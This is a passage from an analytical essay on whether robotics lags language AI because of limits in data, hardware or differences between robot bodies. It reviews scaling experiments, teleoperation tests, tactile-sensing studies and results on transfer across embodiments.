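The company also ran blind A/B tests on real robots to check whether lower prediction error led to better performance. Evaluators compared policies without knowing which was which. Average success rose with the amount of pretraining, even when the policies got only 5.6 hours of task-specific data. The best results, up to 99% success on some tasks, came from combining all the pretraining with more than 550 hours of task-specific data. Different people had recorded the pretraining and fine-tuning data in different places, so the models could not simply have seen the test tasks before.

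Other developers have found similar trends:

- *EgoScale* reports that error falls steadily with the logarithm of the hours of human video, and that lower error goes closely with better performance on real robots.
- *IronMind* (2026), which covers a humanoid with dexterous hands, found the same kind of line from 250 to 10,000 hours. Each tenfold increase in data took another 0.058 off the error.
- *JoyAI-RA 0.5* (2026), on JD.com's model, compared 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of its human video, with the same robot training afterward. Robots did better at each step, in both familiar and unfamiliar settings.
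- *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) tested robots on tasks without any fine-tuning. As the training set grew in four steps to 30,000 hours, the success rate of one of its two robots rose from 13.4% to 21.0%, 23.5% and 31.1%.

*GE-Act 2.0* provides unusually direct evidence because it measures success on tasks the robot has not practiced. Even with 30,000 hours of data, the robot failed at more than two-thirds of its attempts. The paper describes the test as a practical comparison that does not equalize computation across models, so some of the improvement could have come from longer training instead of more data.

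### What "no plateau" means for DYNA-2

DYNA-2 covers the widest range of data sizes. Its developers trained one design on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 hours of human video. Each larger set contained all of the smaller one and kept the same mix of sources, so little besides the amount of data changed. They first scored each model's predictions against recordings of robots doing 39 tasks, though none of the models had trained on robot data. The predictions improved with more video. They then gave each model up to ten hours of robot data per task and tested it on 14 tasks. According to topicqueue, the average scores, from the least video to the most, were 20%, 28%, 45% and 53%.

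Dyna Robotics says that performance improves with every added hour "without hitting plateaus". That is true of the average, but the amount of data needed for each gain rises very quickly. The first eight points took 9,000 extra hours of video, and the last eight took 900,000. Such progress looks like a straight line on a chart where each step along the bottom axis means ten times as much data, even though each added hour contributes less and less. The same is true of *IronMind*'s line.

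The gain from the last step may also come largely from one task. DYNA-2 never turned the key in a lockbox when trained on 100,000 hours of video or less, but succeeded 90% of the time when trained on a million. If all 14 tasks count equally and this one is scored on the same scale, it contributed more than six of the eight points gained in that step. The other 13 tasks would then have gained less than two points on average from ten times as much video.

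An optimistic reading of the lockbox result is that some skills may need every step to go right, so they appear all at once when the data passes a threshold. But one jump on one task is weak evidence for this. As topicqueue points out, the release's headline figure, a rise from 20% to 80–90%, also comes from a single manufacturing task.

Dyna Robotics designed, ran and scored these tests itself and has not released the model. However, 27 of the 39 tasks in the prediction test come from a public dataset, so other laboratories could check part of the result with their own models. The basic trend is very likely right, since many groups have found it, but how steep it is for useful work is much less certain.

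### When more of the same stops helping

Other experiments have found that the gains from more data shrink as the dataset grows. In *Choose What to Manipulate*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) varied the number of objects in the training data and the number of demonstrations per object. The tasks included throwing a named piece of rubbish into a bin and fetching a drink from a shelf, with similar-looking objects nearby as distractions. They trained 76 policies on different portions of the data and tested each 480 times on objects and in surroundings absent from its training data. Evaluators scored the trials without knowing which policy they were watching.

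Increasing the number of training objects from one to sixteen improved results throughout, but doubling the demonstrations per object often didn't. In the rubbish task, using all the demonstrations instead of half gave clearly better results with four kinds of object, but made almost no difference with sixteen. The researchers recommend about 50 demonstrations of each of about 16 kinds of object, which took their policies to a score of about 85%.

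Wu and colleagues then fitted curves to the gap between each score and a perfect one. A power law, the type of formula used for GEN-0, fitted fairly well. An exponential curve and a curve that levels off above zero both fitted better, the exponential by a wider margin. They conclude that returns diminish as the policy approaches an upper limit.

This conflicts less with GEN-0's result than it seems to. An exponential curve closes a gap faster than a power law does, so the exponential fit isn't evidence that more data had stopped helping. The policies were running out of room to improve, since a policy that scores 85% can gain at most 15 points. The curve was also fitted to only five amounts of data, from one object to sixteen, on two tasks.

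The study suggests that performance on a narrow task stops improving after fairly little data, but a household contains thousands of tasks. Data on a new task is more useful than extra hours of a task the robot can already do, which add almost nothing. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) similarly distinguishes data that widens the range of situations a policy can handle from data that makes one skill more exact.

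### Quality and diversity against volume

Generalist similarly concluded from its own experiments that the quality and diversity of data matter more than the amount. It pretrained models on eight datasets from three groups of collectors. In some datasets people did specific assigned tasks, in some they did whatever they liked, and others were in between. The company then fine-tuned each model on ten long tasks and compared the results.

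The differences were real but small. On tasks that needed dexterity, the prediction error with the worst dataset was less than 5% higher than with the best. Adding variety didn't always help. When the company combined two of one partner's datasets, the error was higher than with either alone, though a second measure, which penalizes a policy for actions unlike the demonstrated ones, mostly improved. The company didn't publish the size of each dataset, so outsiders can't use this comparison to weigh diversity against volume. The claim is plausible, and Wu and colleagues' experiment supports it better than Generalist's table does.

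Teleoperation shows how poor quality can reduce the amount of usable data. Operators often can't feel what the robot touches, so their control is clumsy, and as Potter understands it, only a fraction of what they record is useful for training. Generalist argues that its wearable devices avoid much of this problem because people wearing them move at normal speed and feel what they are handling. If so, an hour of data from a person wearing the devices could be more useful than an hour from a teleoperated robot, even though the robot's data matches its body exactly.

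### Is robotics still limited by data?

The GEN-0 announcement presented its 270,000 hours of data under the heading "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data", but others in the industry were still complaining of a shortage well into 2026. In July, Yao Maoqing, an executive at the humanoid maker AgiBot, said that data about the physical world was far from adequate compared with what language models have (Chen 2026, *China's robot firms' lament*). In September, robot makers told Yicai Global that supply was growing quickly but quality was inconsistent. One founder said that purpose-built collection sites lack the complexity of real factories and shops.

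Having a lot of data evidently doesn't end complaints of a shortage. Maniformer, an AgiBot subsidiary, reported in the same Yicai article that it had gathered over a million hours of what it called high-quality data without using robots. That is as much as DYNA-2 used, yet an executive of the same group had said two months earlier that there was far too little data.

Part of the disagreement is about what "limited" means. Generalist may mean that it can collect about as much data as it can use, but its own scaling law implies that more data would still help. In August 2026, Generalist reported that GEN-1.5 had been pretraining for over eight months and that its prediction error was still falling, although changes to the model's design during those months also contributed to the fall. The company did not yet see where the curve would level off. Generalist is therefore still limited by data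 in the sense that matters for the knowledge-bottleneck hypothesis.

The scarcest data is probably what robots record while doing real work. It is hard to get because customers won't accept a robot until it is already fairly good. A co-founder of the Chinese company Robotera told Yicai that a robot should reach about 70 out of 100 before it goes to work, and can then use the data it records there to improve to 90 or more. Goldberg's proposal to put conventional engineering into early robots is also meant to make them good enough to deploy.

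All of these sources have a commercial interest in what they say about data. Generalist and Dyna Robotics want customers to believe that their datasets are large enough to matter, collection companies benefit from talk of a shortage, and Goldberg recommends the approach his own company uses. The scaling experiments are better evidence than their slogans.

### Why a good curve does not explain the lag

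The experiments leave little doubt that more and better data improves robots at today's scale. But data explains the gap between robotics and language only if a robot policy trained on a language-sized dataset would be roughly as capable at physical tasks as language models are at written ones. Nobody has come close to testing this. Even DYNA-2's million hours would have to grow about 900-fold, or almost three more tenfold steps, to reach Goldberg's figure. If each step added eight points, as the last one did, the average on its 14 tasks would reach about 77%, but there is no particular reason to expect the gains to continue at that rate.

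A scaling curve can also hide a limit that data will not remove. Suppose the true relation is

$$L(D) = A + \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $A$ is the error that remains however much data of this kind the model gets. A camera that can't detect when a cup starts to slip, for example, would add to $A$. While the second term is much larger than $A$, the measurements will lie close to a pure power law, and researchers could easily miss the floor. Some limits would not appear in $L$ at all. Prediction error compares a policy's actions with a demonstration, so it can't reveal anything about tasks that are impossible to demonstrate with the available gripper.

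The curves also do little to settle the argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky, because each experiment changed the data while keeping the learning method essentially fixed.

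## Is the hardware to blame?

Hardware is the most obvious rival explanation for robots' lag, and many people take it for granted. If a robot's hand is too weak to hold a pan still, more data won't help it clean the pan. Someone who had always blamed hardware started a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Are robotics bottlenecked on hardware or software?*, after hearing a person at a meetup blame software and realizing that they didn't know which it was. One reply suggested looking at what robots can do when people control them.

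### The teleoperation test

If a person can complete a task by steering a robot remotely, seeing only what its cameras see, the robot's joints, motors, hands and sensors must be good enough for that task. If a policy then fails at the same task on the same robot, the hardware isn't the cause.

The LessWrong participant pointed out that teleoperated robots can fold sheets, move boxes and get around cluttered rooms, and that they cost little compared with salaries. The participant expected billions of robots to be deployed within a few years if a cheap algorithm could steer them as well as an ordinary person with the same sensors and hours of practice. A reader commenting on Inference Magazine's essay made a similar argument, and added that people get good at steering an unfamiliar robot within hours.

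Robots have passed this test on some delicate work. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026, operators wearing motion-tracking gloves controlled the robot hands that won first place in connecting cables, fixing nails and opening bottles, with five minutes allowed for each task. This account comes from MANUS, which makes the gloves, in *Gold Medals at the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026). Epoch AI found autonomous robots severely limited at tasks that include connecting cables inside a PC.

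In *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras*, Yang, Tangri and colleagues (2026) recorded people demonstrating tasks on a robot arm, then trained policies on the successful recordings. People got a plug into its socket in 202 of 231 recorded attempts (87%). The best policy succeeded in 30 of 60 (50%), so the arm could do the job much more often than the policy did.

Passing the test shows that the robot's hardware is good enough for that task, but it doesn't show what is wrong with the policy. Too little data, an inefficient learning method or too small a network would each produce the same result.

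Another participant in the LessWrong discussion thought robots were "more bottlenecked on cost and flexibility" than on capability. People are still much cheaper than robots for many jobs, and a general-purpose robot also competes with purpose-built machines that do fewer jobs more cheaply or reliably. Someone else replied that cost depends on the control software. A fairly cheap robot would be good enough if the software were perfect, but because it isn't, developers pay for better sensors, custom grippers and controlled surroundings to make up for its mistakes.

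### What the test misses

The test is much less informative when the operator fails too, because the controls may be at fault rather than the robot. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* (2025), the roboticist Benjie Holson writes that operators usually can't feel forces at the robot's wrists, have no sense of touch, and can do little with its fingers except open and close them. He guessed from videos that robots were accurate to about 1–3 centimeters, and he blamed this imprecision more on teleoperation than on the models. In 2008 he worked on a robot that had a hand with 22 degrees of freedom on one arm and a big two-finger gripper on the other. The hand was so hard to control that he did most teleoperated tasks with the gripper.

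These failures also tend to be missing from the record. Developers mostly train policies on successful demonstrations, so policies learn from teleoperation only the skills that an operator could already perform. A survey of such policies will therefore make the hardware look adequate almost regardless of whether it is.

Operators are often slow as well, and a robot that takes five minutes to open a bottle is not much use. But the robot's body may be able to work faster than its operator does. In the G1 trials described earlier, the policy was slightly faster than the expert operator. Physical Intelligence reported in March 2026 that a few hours of reinforcement learning data had increased its policies' throughput on precise tasks.

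The operator may also have information that the policy lacks. Many operators stand near the robot and watch it directly, which could account for some of the gap in plug insertion. Even an operator who sees only the camera images has a lifetime of experience handling objects, and can judge roughly how heavy a bag is from how it sags. That operator's success shows that cameras are enough for someone who already knows how objects feel, which a policy might not be able to learn from images alone.

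### The Robot Olympics

Holson thought robots were good at folding laundry because a towel doesn't require much force from the wrist, a simple pinch will hold it, the camera image shows whether the grip is good, and an error of a centimeter or two does no harm. In September 2025 he proposed 15 chores that he expected to break at least one of these conditions. An entry had to be an uncut, normal-speed video of a general-purpose robot working on its own, and the robot could take up to ten times as long as Holson had.

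In the table, "done" without a name means that Physical Intelligence's robots did the task.

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob: done by IHMC Robotics | Self-closing push door: unclaimed | Self-closing pull door: done |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt: done | Turn a sock inside out: done | Hang a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out: not attempted |
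| Tools | Clean a window with spray and paper towels: done | Make a peanut butter sandwich: done | Unlock a door with a key: done in an easier form |
| Fingertips | Roll matched socks: done by Sunday Robotics | Use a dog poop bag: done | Peel an orange by hand: done only with a tool |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter: done | Clean peanut butter off the gripper: done | Wash a greasy pan: done |

Holson had expected the hardest tasks to take a year or more, and the dress shirt three to ten years. Physical Intelligence published its results in December 2025. Its policies finished the task in 52% of attempts and on average completed 72% of the steps. Learning to turn the sock took about eight hours of new data. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* (2026) credits the company with 11 of the 15 tasks, which seems to include the orange, but Physical Intelligence doesn't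 count the orange because using a tool broke the rules.

The robots had simple two-finger grippers and no force sensors. Holson had thought that spreading peanut butter and wiping glass would need force feedback, and that handling keys and turning socks would need hands with many fingers. In a passage reprinted in Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*, he writes that he was wrong about all of this.

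Cameras supplied some of the missing information. Holson told Scientific American that a wrist camera sits close enough to the fingers to show how things deform. The gripper's rubber bends as it squeezes, and when the robot spreads peanut butter, the knife flexes and the bread gives way. The policy can estimate the force from these changes. Holson had expected robots to need new sensors, but more demonstrations were enough.

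The company's comparison with a model that had no robot pretraining, described earlier, supports the same conclusion. On the same hardware, that model completed only 9% of the steps on average.

Some of the successes are weaker than the table suggests. In Holson's version of the key task, someone drops a keyring into the robot's hand, and the robot has to move the right key into position and insert it into the lock. Physical Intelligence's robot picked the key up from a table and could use both grippers to turn it around. Holson set a harder second round in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, where he still listed the one-handed version as unclaimed. He also reported complaints that the robots' cleaning was more for show than effective, and added a task that requires the robot to remove a ketchup spill completely.

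Hardware ruled out only two of the 15 tasks on the original list, though an expert had chosen the list partly to expose weak hands and missing sensors. Physical Intelligence judged the dress shirt and peeling the orange by hand to be physically impossible for its gripper. The second round would probably reveal more such cases, since it includes catching an egg, throwing a yo-yo and sorting playing cards within one hand. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Training General Robots for Any Task*, Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence blame robots' slow progress on a lack of intelligence and not on hardware at all. Their company builds that intelligence, so they have a stake in this explanation, and its own finding about the shirt is a counterexample.

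### How much does touch matter?

Rodney Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the Baxter factory robot, is the best-known defender of the opposite view. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argues that the companies training humanoids on videos of people's hands are wasting their money, because dexterity depends on touch. Each human fingertip has about a thousand touch receptors, and researchers have found fifteen families of neurons involved in touch. Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are anesthetized, and she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long.

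She did light the match, though. Losing feeling in her most sensitive skin only made her slow and clumsy, even though she had relied on it all her life. But she could still feel the rest of her hand and the forces in her muscles, and a robot with only cameras has neither sense.

Brooks's main argument is about data. Machine learning succeeded with speech, he says, because telephone engineers had already worked out which parts of the sound a listener needs. Images and text had similar histories. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and play back touch, so there is no suitable data to train on. This argument is closer to the knowledge-bottleneck hypothesis than to blaming hardware alone. Better sensors would help partly because they would let people record the missing data.

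Brooks cited Holson's tasks to show how far humanoids had to go, and mentioned hanging the shirt and cleaning peanut butter off the hand. Three months later, Physical Intelligence's robot did the peanut butter task with only cameras to guide it.

Controlled tests do show that touch can help a great deal. Yang, Tangri and colleagues put cheap pressure-sensing pads inside a gripper's fingers and trained policies with and without the pads' signal, and with and without a wrist camera. For each task, all the policies learned from the same set of about 200 demonstrations and had two other cameras. Each policy got 60 trials.

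| Task | No touch, no wrist camera | Wrist camera only | Touch only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a marker out of an opaque bag | 22% | 50% | 82% | 72% |
| Push a plug into a socket | 15% | 33% | 47% | 50% |
| Wipe a whiteboard | 22% | 47% | 72% | 65% |

Adding touch sensing raised success on the bag task by 60 points with no extra demonstrations. It made no difference to placing a rigid block, which the cameras could see clearly. The study used one arm, one type of sensor and one training run per policy, so the exact figures could easily shift. The researchers also can't explain why adding the wrist camera to touch sometimes seemed to hurt performance. But the large gains on the bag and the whiteboard are hard to attribute to chance, so the lack of touch sensing did limit performance on these tasks with this much data.

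This experiment doesn't show whether the robot needs to feel while it works, or only while it learns. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested that in *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation*. They first trained a "teacher" policy that had touch sensors, then a "student" that had only cameras, an instruction and the robot's joint positions. The student learned to match the teacher's actions and internal calculations, as well as the human demonstrations. On four real tasks, with 20 trials each, an ordinary policy without touch succeeded 50% of the time, the teacher 76.25% and the student 72.5%. The student therefore kept about six-sevenths of the benefit without touch sensors.

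The student is much like the human operator who watches a camera feed and knows how things feel. Its success suggests that touch sensors may be most valuable for collecting knowledge, at least for tasks like wiping a board or moving chips. But when sorting balls, the teacher succeeded in every trial and the student in only 80%, barely better than the ordinary policy's 75%, so the robot probably needs to feel while it does that task. When inserting a USB plug, the ordinary policy succeeded in 5% of trials and both the teacher and the student in only 25%, so something besides touch was lacking.

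However, better training cannot make a weak robot hand stronger. Inference Magazine lists a payload of 9 kilograms for the NASA Robonaut 2 hand and 4 kilograms for the Shadow Dexterous Hand, while an average man can lift about 20 kilograms with each hand. According to Brooks, nobody has built jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use, and factories still mostly use grippers with two parallel jaws, a design from the 1960s.

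### What precision costs in data

*The Curse of Precision* offers a way to put sensors and data into one formula. In simulation, a robot arm learned by imitation to push a square peg into a square hole. The researchers varied the clearance between peg and hole from 10 millimeters down to 4 and trained policies on different numbers of demonstrations. They found that the number needed for a given success rate follows

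$$\log_2 N = \frac{m}{P-c} + n$$

where $N$ is the number of demonstrations and $P$ is the clearance in millimeters. The constants $m$ and $n$ depend on the task and the target success rate. The constant $c$ is the finest precision that the whole system can reach. As $P$ gets close to $c$, the denominator approaches zero and the amount of data needed grows without limit.

The published constants make sense only if the logarithms are base 2. With natural logarithms, the predicted failure rate for a policy trained on 1,000 demonstrations would be above 100% at the easiest clearance.

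For 50% success the fitted values are $m = 8.59$, $n = 7.62$ and $c = 2.35$. At a clearance of 10 millimeters, this gives 8.59/7.65 + 7.62 = 8.74, and $2^{8.74}$ is about 430 demonstrations. The table repeats the calculation for tighter holes, and for 90% success, where $m = 28.62$ and $n = 7.42$. The paper mentions training sets of 200 to 2,000 demonstrations, so an asterisk marks any figure above 2,000 as an extrapolation.

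| Clearance | Demonstrations for 50% success | Demonstrations for 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | about 430 | about 2,300* |
| 5 mm | about 1,900 | about 300,000* |
| 4 mm | about 7,300* | about 29 million* |

Halving the clearance from 10 millimeters to 5 takes a bit more than four times as much data, and removing one more millimeter takes almost four times as much again. The larger extrapolations are rough. The paper fits a separate curve of success against data for each clearance, and the curve for 4 millimeters gives about 5,300 demonstrations instead of 7,300. Even so, the 90% column suggests that a policy can get a peg in half the time with a manageable dataset and still need an impractical amount of data to become reliable.

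The policies in these calculations had two cameras, one fixed and one on the wrist. When the researchers removed the wrist camera, $c$ rose from 2.35 to 3.85 millimeters. According to the formula, no number of demonstrations would then be enough for a 3-millimeter clearance, while with the camera it would be possible but take a very large number.

A policy can only respond to differences that appear in its input. If the fixed camera's image is 256 pixels wide and covers half a meter of table, each pixel spans about 2 millimeters. A peg slightly too far left and one slightly too far right may then produce nearly the same image, though they need opposite corrections. More demonstrations will only add more examples of nearly identical images paired with conflicting actions. A wrist camera views the hole from close up, so the two cases look different and the policy can learn what to do in each.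 Yang, Tangri and colleagues saw an effect of this sort on a real arm, where adding a wrist camera raised success at plug insertion from 15% to 33% with the same demonstrations.

The value of $c$ also depends on the demonstrations, so it doesn't measure hardware alone. The original demonstrations came from a scripted program that paused at the hole to make two small corrections. These corrections made the program very reliable, but they made its demonstrations harder to learn from, because similar-looking moments called for different actions. The researchers replaced the program with one that pushed the peg straight in. The new program succeeded only about half the time at 5 millimeters, but policies trained only on its successes had a $c$ of 1.27 millimeters, more than a millimeter lower than before, with the same robot and cameras.

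The limit is also an inference. No test used a clearance below 4 millimeters, each data point came from a single training run, and simulators only approximate how a peg scrapes against a hole. The experiments show that data requirements climb steeply as the hole gets tighter, but it is much less certain whether they ever become infinite.

### Price and production

Hardware can also keep robots out of homes and workplaces without limiting what they can do. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. The component closest to running short is the precision reducer, a gearbox that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. By their estimate, a humanoid needs six reducers of one type. The world makes about 3 million of those a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids, and the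 number of humanoids made in 2025 was about 3% of that.

A shortage of parts therefore can't explain why so few humanoids are at work. Denain and Rivière say most buyers want them for research or marketing, because the robots can't yet do much useful work. Low ability is holding down demand, so manufacturers have had little reason to build more.

If robots' abilities suddenly improved, production capacity would start to matter. Denain and Rivière imagine a huge jump in demand at the end of 2027. They think manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, but that more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. Hands as complicated as those on Tesla's Optimus, with about 50 actuators each, could at least triple the number of reducers per robot. At 15 million a year, the first billion robots would take 67 years, so the LessWrong participant's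 "billions" within a few years looks far too optimistic, at least for humanoids.

Price is harder to separate from ability. Four-legged robots now start at about $1,600, but the Open Robotics participant quoted earlier put a useful two-legged one at $100,000 or more. If a $100,000 humanoid lasted five years and worked 20 hours a day, it would cost about $2.70 an hour, before repairs, electricity and supervision. But robots typically take 3 to 10 times as long as people, so work that takes a person an hour would cost about $8 to $27. Cutting the robot's time on a task from ten times a person's to three times would save as much per task as cutting its price to $30,000.

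## Does experience fail to carry over because robot bodies differ?

Cheaper robots would let laboratories record more episodes, but episodes from one robot may be of little use to another. A language model can learn from almost any text because writers share a language, whereas robots have much less in common. Ai, Christensen and Su (2026) write in *Intelligence Across Embodiments* that different bodies give policies distinct sensorimotor "vocabularies."

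A robot's *embodiment* is its body, including its joints, size, hands, sensors and means of control. *Embodiment mismatch* is a difference between two robots' bodies that makes a motion recorded on one wrong for the other. Even two robots of the same model differ slightly, because motors wear and sensors drift.

### The same reach on two arms

Take two simple arms, each with a shoulder, an elbow and two segments of equal length $l$. If the elbow bends by an angle $\theta$ from straight, the distance from shoulder to hand is

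$$r = 2l\cos(\theta/2)$$

Suppose each arm has to reach a cup 50 centimeters from its shoulder and push it 5 centimeters farther away.

| | 30 cm segments | 50 cm segments |
|---|---|---|
| Elbow bend at the cup | 67° | 120° |
| Elbow bend after the push | 47° | 113° |
| Elbow movement during the push | 20° | 7° |

If the longer arm copied the shorter arm's 67° bend, its hand would stop 83 centimeters from the shoulder, far past the cup. A policy trained only on the shorter arm's joint angles would therefore make the longer arm miss.

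Recording the path of the hand instead removes this problem. "Move the hand 5 centimeters forward" is correct for both arms, and each robot can calculate its own joint angles from it, a calculation called inverse kinematics. One network can then train on episodes from both. Developers often also tell the network which body it is controlling. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, covers some models that receive a text description of the robot and others that learn a separate code for each robot and dataset.

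A shared format doesn't help when the second robot needs a different method. Ai, Christensen and Su give the example of a robot that unfolds a garment by shaking it. A robot that can't move that fast has to unfold the garment in slow steps, and converting joint angles won't turn one method into the other.

Open X-Embodiment (2023), the best-known early attempt to pool robot data, put episodes from 22 robots at 21 institutions into a common format. According to *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, a policy trained on the pool beat the original methods in four of five settings with little data. Where a robot had plenty of its own data, the pooled policy was no better than one trained on that robot's data alone.

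### Folding shirts on an arm that never practiced it

A harder test came in April 2026 with π0.7, a successor to the model from the Robot Olympics. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues had the model fold T-shirts with two UR5e industrial arms. Physical Intelligence had recorded most of its folding demonstrations on two much smaller, lighter arms and none on the UR5e, which it had used only for other tasks. The UR5e arms are also mounted differently around the table and harder to steer precisely. The company's announcement, *π0.7* (2026), lists the UR5e pair among the robots with the least training data.

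Each trial began with a shirt lying flat. The robot earned a point for each of three folds and up to three more for neatness, and only a full score counted as a success. π0.7 succeeded 80% of the time and earned 85.6% of the points on average. A second network generated pictures to show it how the scene should look at the end of the current step, and it did less well without them.

For comparison, ten of the company's most experienced operators controlled the same arms. They averaged 375 hours of teleoperation experience and knew the small robot well, but none had folded a shirt with the UR5e. Each made three attempts without a warm-up, with the same starting position, time limit and scoring as the policy. Over these 30 trials, they succeeded 80.6% of the time and earned 90.9% of the points.

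As in the teleoperation tests described earlier, the operators' results control for the limits of the hardware. The two sides also had roughly the same experience, since both had folded shirts on the small robot and neither had on the UR5e.

The UR5e folding result doesn't show how much the missing data lowered performance. To measure that, the company would have had to train another copy of the policy with UR5e folding data. The missing data probably lowered performance somewhat, because π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks it has trained on, but 60–80% of the time on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot.

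The match is also less exact than it looks. With 30 trials, the operators' true success rate could easily be from about 63% to 90%, and the paper doesn't state how many trials the policy had. (Thirty trials can't produce a rate of 80.6%, so the count or the rate must be slightly off.) Still, the policy's success rate was clearly in the same range as that of skilled people, which is impressive for a robot with no folding data of its own.

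The policy moved differently from the small robot, whose operators often tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table. On the UR5e it brought the gripper straight down, which suits the larger arms. It may have learned this grasp from the UR5e's other tasks. *EgoX* (2026) found that adding recordings of a robot's other tasks improved results in unfamiliar conditions for every pairing of task and robot tested, so experience with a body seems to help even when the task is new.

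π0.7 also managed this while commanding the joints directly, without the shared hand-path format. The company had compared the two formats on its earlier models and found no substantial difference. A large enough network can apparently learn the conversion between bodies by itself.

### Training on a thousand bodies

π0.7 had at least some data from the UR5e. In March 2026, *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer* (2026) called transfer with no data at all from the target robot "impractically difficult". For walking, researchers had already done it.

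Ai, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion*, generated 1,012 simulated robots with two, four or six legs, varying the length of their limbs, the number of knees and the range of each joint. They set aside about a fifth of the bodies for testing. For each of the other 817 they trained an expert policy by reinforcement learning, and then trained a single policy to imitate all the experts. It chooses its actions as

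$$a_t = \pi(s_t, \varphi(e), v_t)$$

where $s_t$ is what the robot senses, $v_t$ is the commanded velocity, and $\varphi(e)$ describes the body $e$ joint by joint. For a new robot, the researchers only had to supply a new $\varphi(e)$.

The more bodies the policy had trained on, the better it walked on unfamiliar ones. The gains leveled off at around 100 bodies for robots with four or six legs but continued for robots with two. When the policy trained on only 5% of the bodies, collecting more data on each soon stopped improving performance, so the variety of bodies mattered and not just the volume of data.

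The full policy then controlled two real robots that were not in its training set, a four-legged Unitree Go2 and a Unitree H1 humanoid, though it controlled the humanoid less well. When the researchers restricted one of the Go2's knees, the robot limped but kept walking. In *Multi-Embodiment Locomotion at Scale with extreme Embodiment Randomization*, Bohlinger and Peters (2025) later trained a policy on 50 robot designs with up to 10 million variations. That policy also worked on unfamiliar real robots.

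Simulation suits walking better than any other skill, so the same approach might have failed for arms. In *OmniAct*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried it with about a million simulated arms, training a policy to pick up and place objects and to open and close things. The policy succeeded 63.0% of the time on simulated arms and scenes outside its training data, compared with 17.8% for Physical Intelligence's π0.5. The comparison favors OmniAct because it had trained in the simulator used for the test.

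The real-world test is more informative. On an arm it had never trained on, OmniAct completed 13 of 20 pick-and-place trials, while a competing policy that had trained on that arm completed 7. Twenty trials are too few to rank the two policies, but they are enough to show that transfer can now work for simple jobs without any data from the target robot.

Pooling can also make performance worse. In *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026), two humanoids walked worse after training on many robots' recordings than after training on only their own. This happened only when the pool included many poor performances. With expert recordings, the pooled policies did as well as the separate ones.

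### People as another kind of body

Most of the new data comes from people, whose bodies differ from a robot's much more than robot arms differ from each other. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) treated people as one more robot. They tracked people's hands in head-camera video and recorded the motion in the same format as a robot's hand path. They left out how far the hand had closed, which is hard to estimate from video, so the policy learned to use its gripper from robot data alone.

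Researchers collected 3 to 5 hours of human video for each of four tasks and fine-tuned π0.5 on an equal mix of this video and robot data from the most similar task. Each test included something that appeared only in the human video.

| Task | Shown only by people | Score with robot data only | Score with human video added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | The kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | The home | 25% | 50% |
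| Clearing a table | Some of the objects | 53% | 63% |
| Packing eggs | Sorting them by color | 57% | 78% |

They then repeated the experiment with models whose robot pretraining was less varied. With no robot pretraining, or with a quarter of the usual variety of scenes and tasks, human video didn't help. With three-quarters or more, it clearly helped, and it helped most when the pretraining also included other kinds of robots. As variety increased, the network's internal representations of human and robot data also began to overlap. Kareer and colleagues think the network had learned features common to both bodies. That fits the results, although the overlap could be a side effect rather than the cause of the improvement.

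Human video was nearly as useful as data from the target robot on the egg and dresser tasks, but clearly less useful for clearing the table. On that task, 400 demonstrations from a different robot arm also helped, but less than the target robot's own data.

Alibaba's *λ0* (October 2026) relies much more on engineering. People did 500 hours of everyday jobs wearing body trackers and a camera at the height of a humanoid's. Software replaced their forearms in the video with images of robot arms. It also adjusted their movements for the robot's height, its joints and how it actually moves when carrying out a command. In a check on 50 tasks, the last two adjustments reduced the average error in hand position from 17 centimeters, which would be enough to miss a cup completely, to 3.8, which would still be too large for inserting a plug.

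Adding these human recordings to the same robot demonstrations raised the humanoid's average progress on real tasks from 59.9% to 80.4%. It fully completed 62.5% of its attempts. In a separate test, policies trained on human demonstrations of a task but no robot demonstrations of it averaged 51.7% progress on whole-body handling and 76.2% on tasks with longer walks.

Finger movements transfer much less well. *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) kept the robot data fixed and increased the human data a hundredfold, to about 1,850 hours. Errors in predicting the robot's wrist position fell by 10–20%, but errors in predicting wrist rotation and fingertip position did not fall consistently. In simulated tasks, success rose from 38.3% to 43.8% for one type of model and from 39.6% to 45.4% for another. These gains amount to 13 and 14 more successes in 240 trials, so luck could explain part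 of them.

Yuan and colleagues suggest two causes. Hand tracking from video is too inaccurate to capture small finger movements. Even with better tracking, a robot hand may need different adjustments from a human one to keep hold of the same object.

In a small test in *EWAM* (2026), a policy fine-tuned on 90 robot episodes succeeded 70% of the time. When human episodes replaced 30 of the robot ones, the success rate was 40%, though pretraining on human data raised this to 60%. The test didn't include a policy trained on the 60 robot episodes alone, so it isn't clear whether the human episodes did harm or were just less useful than the robot episodes they replaced.

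### A rival cause, or a cause of the shortage?

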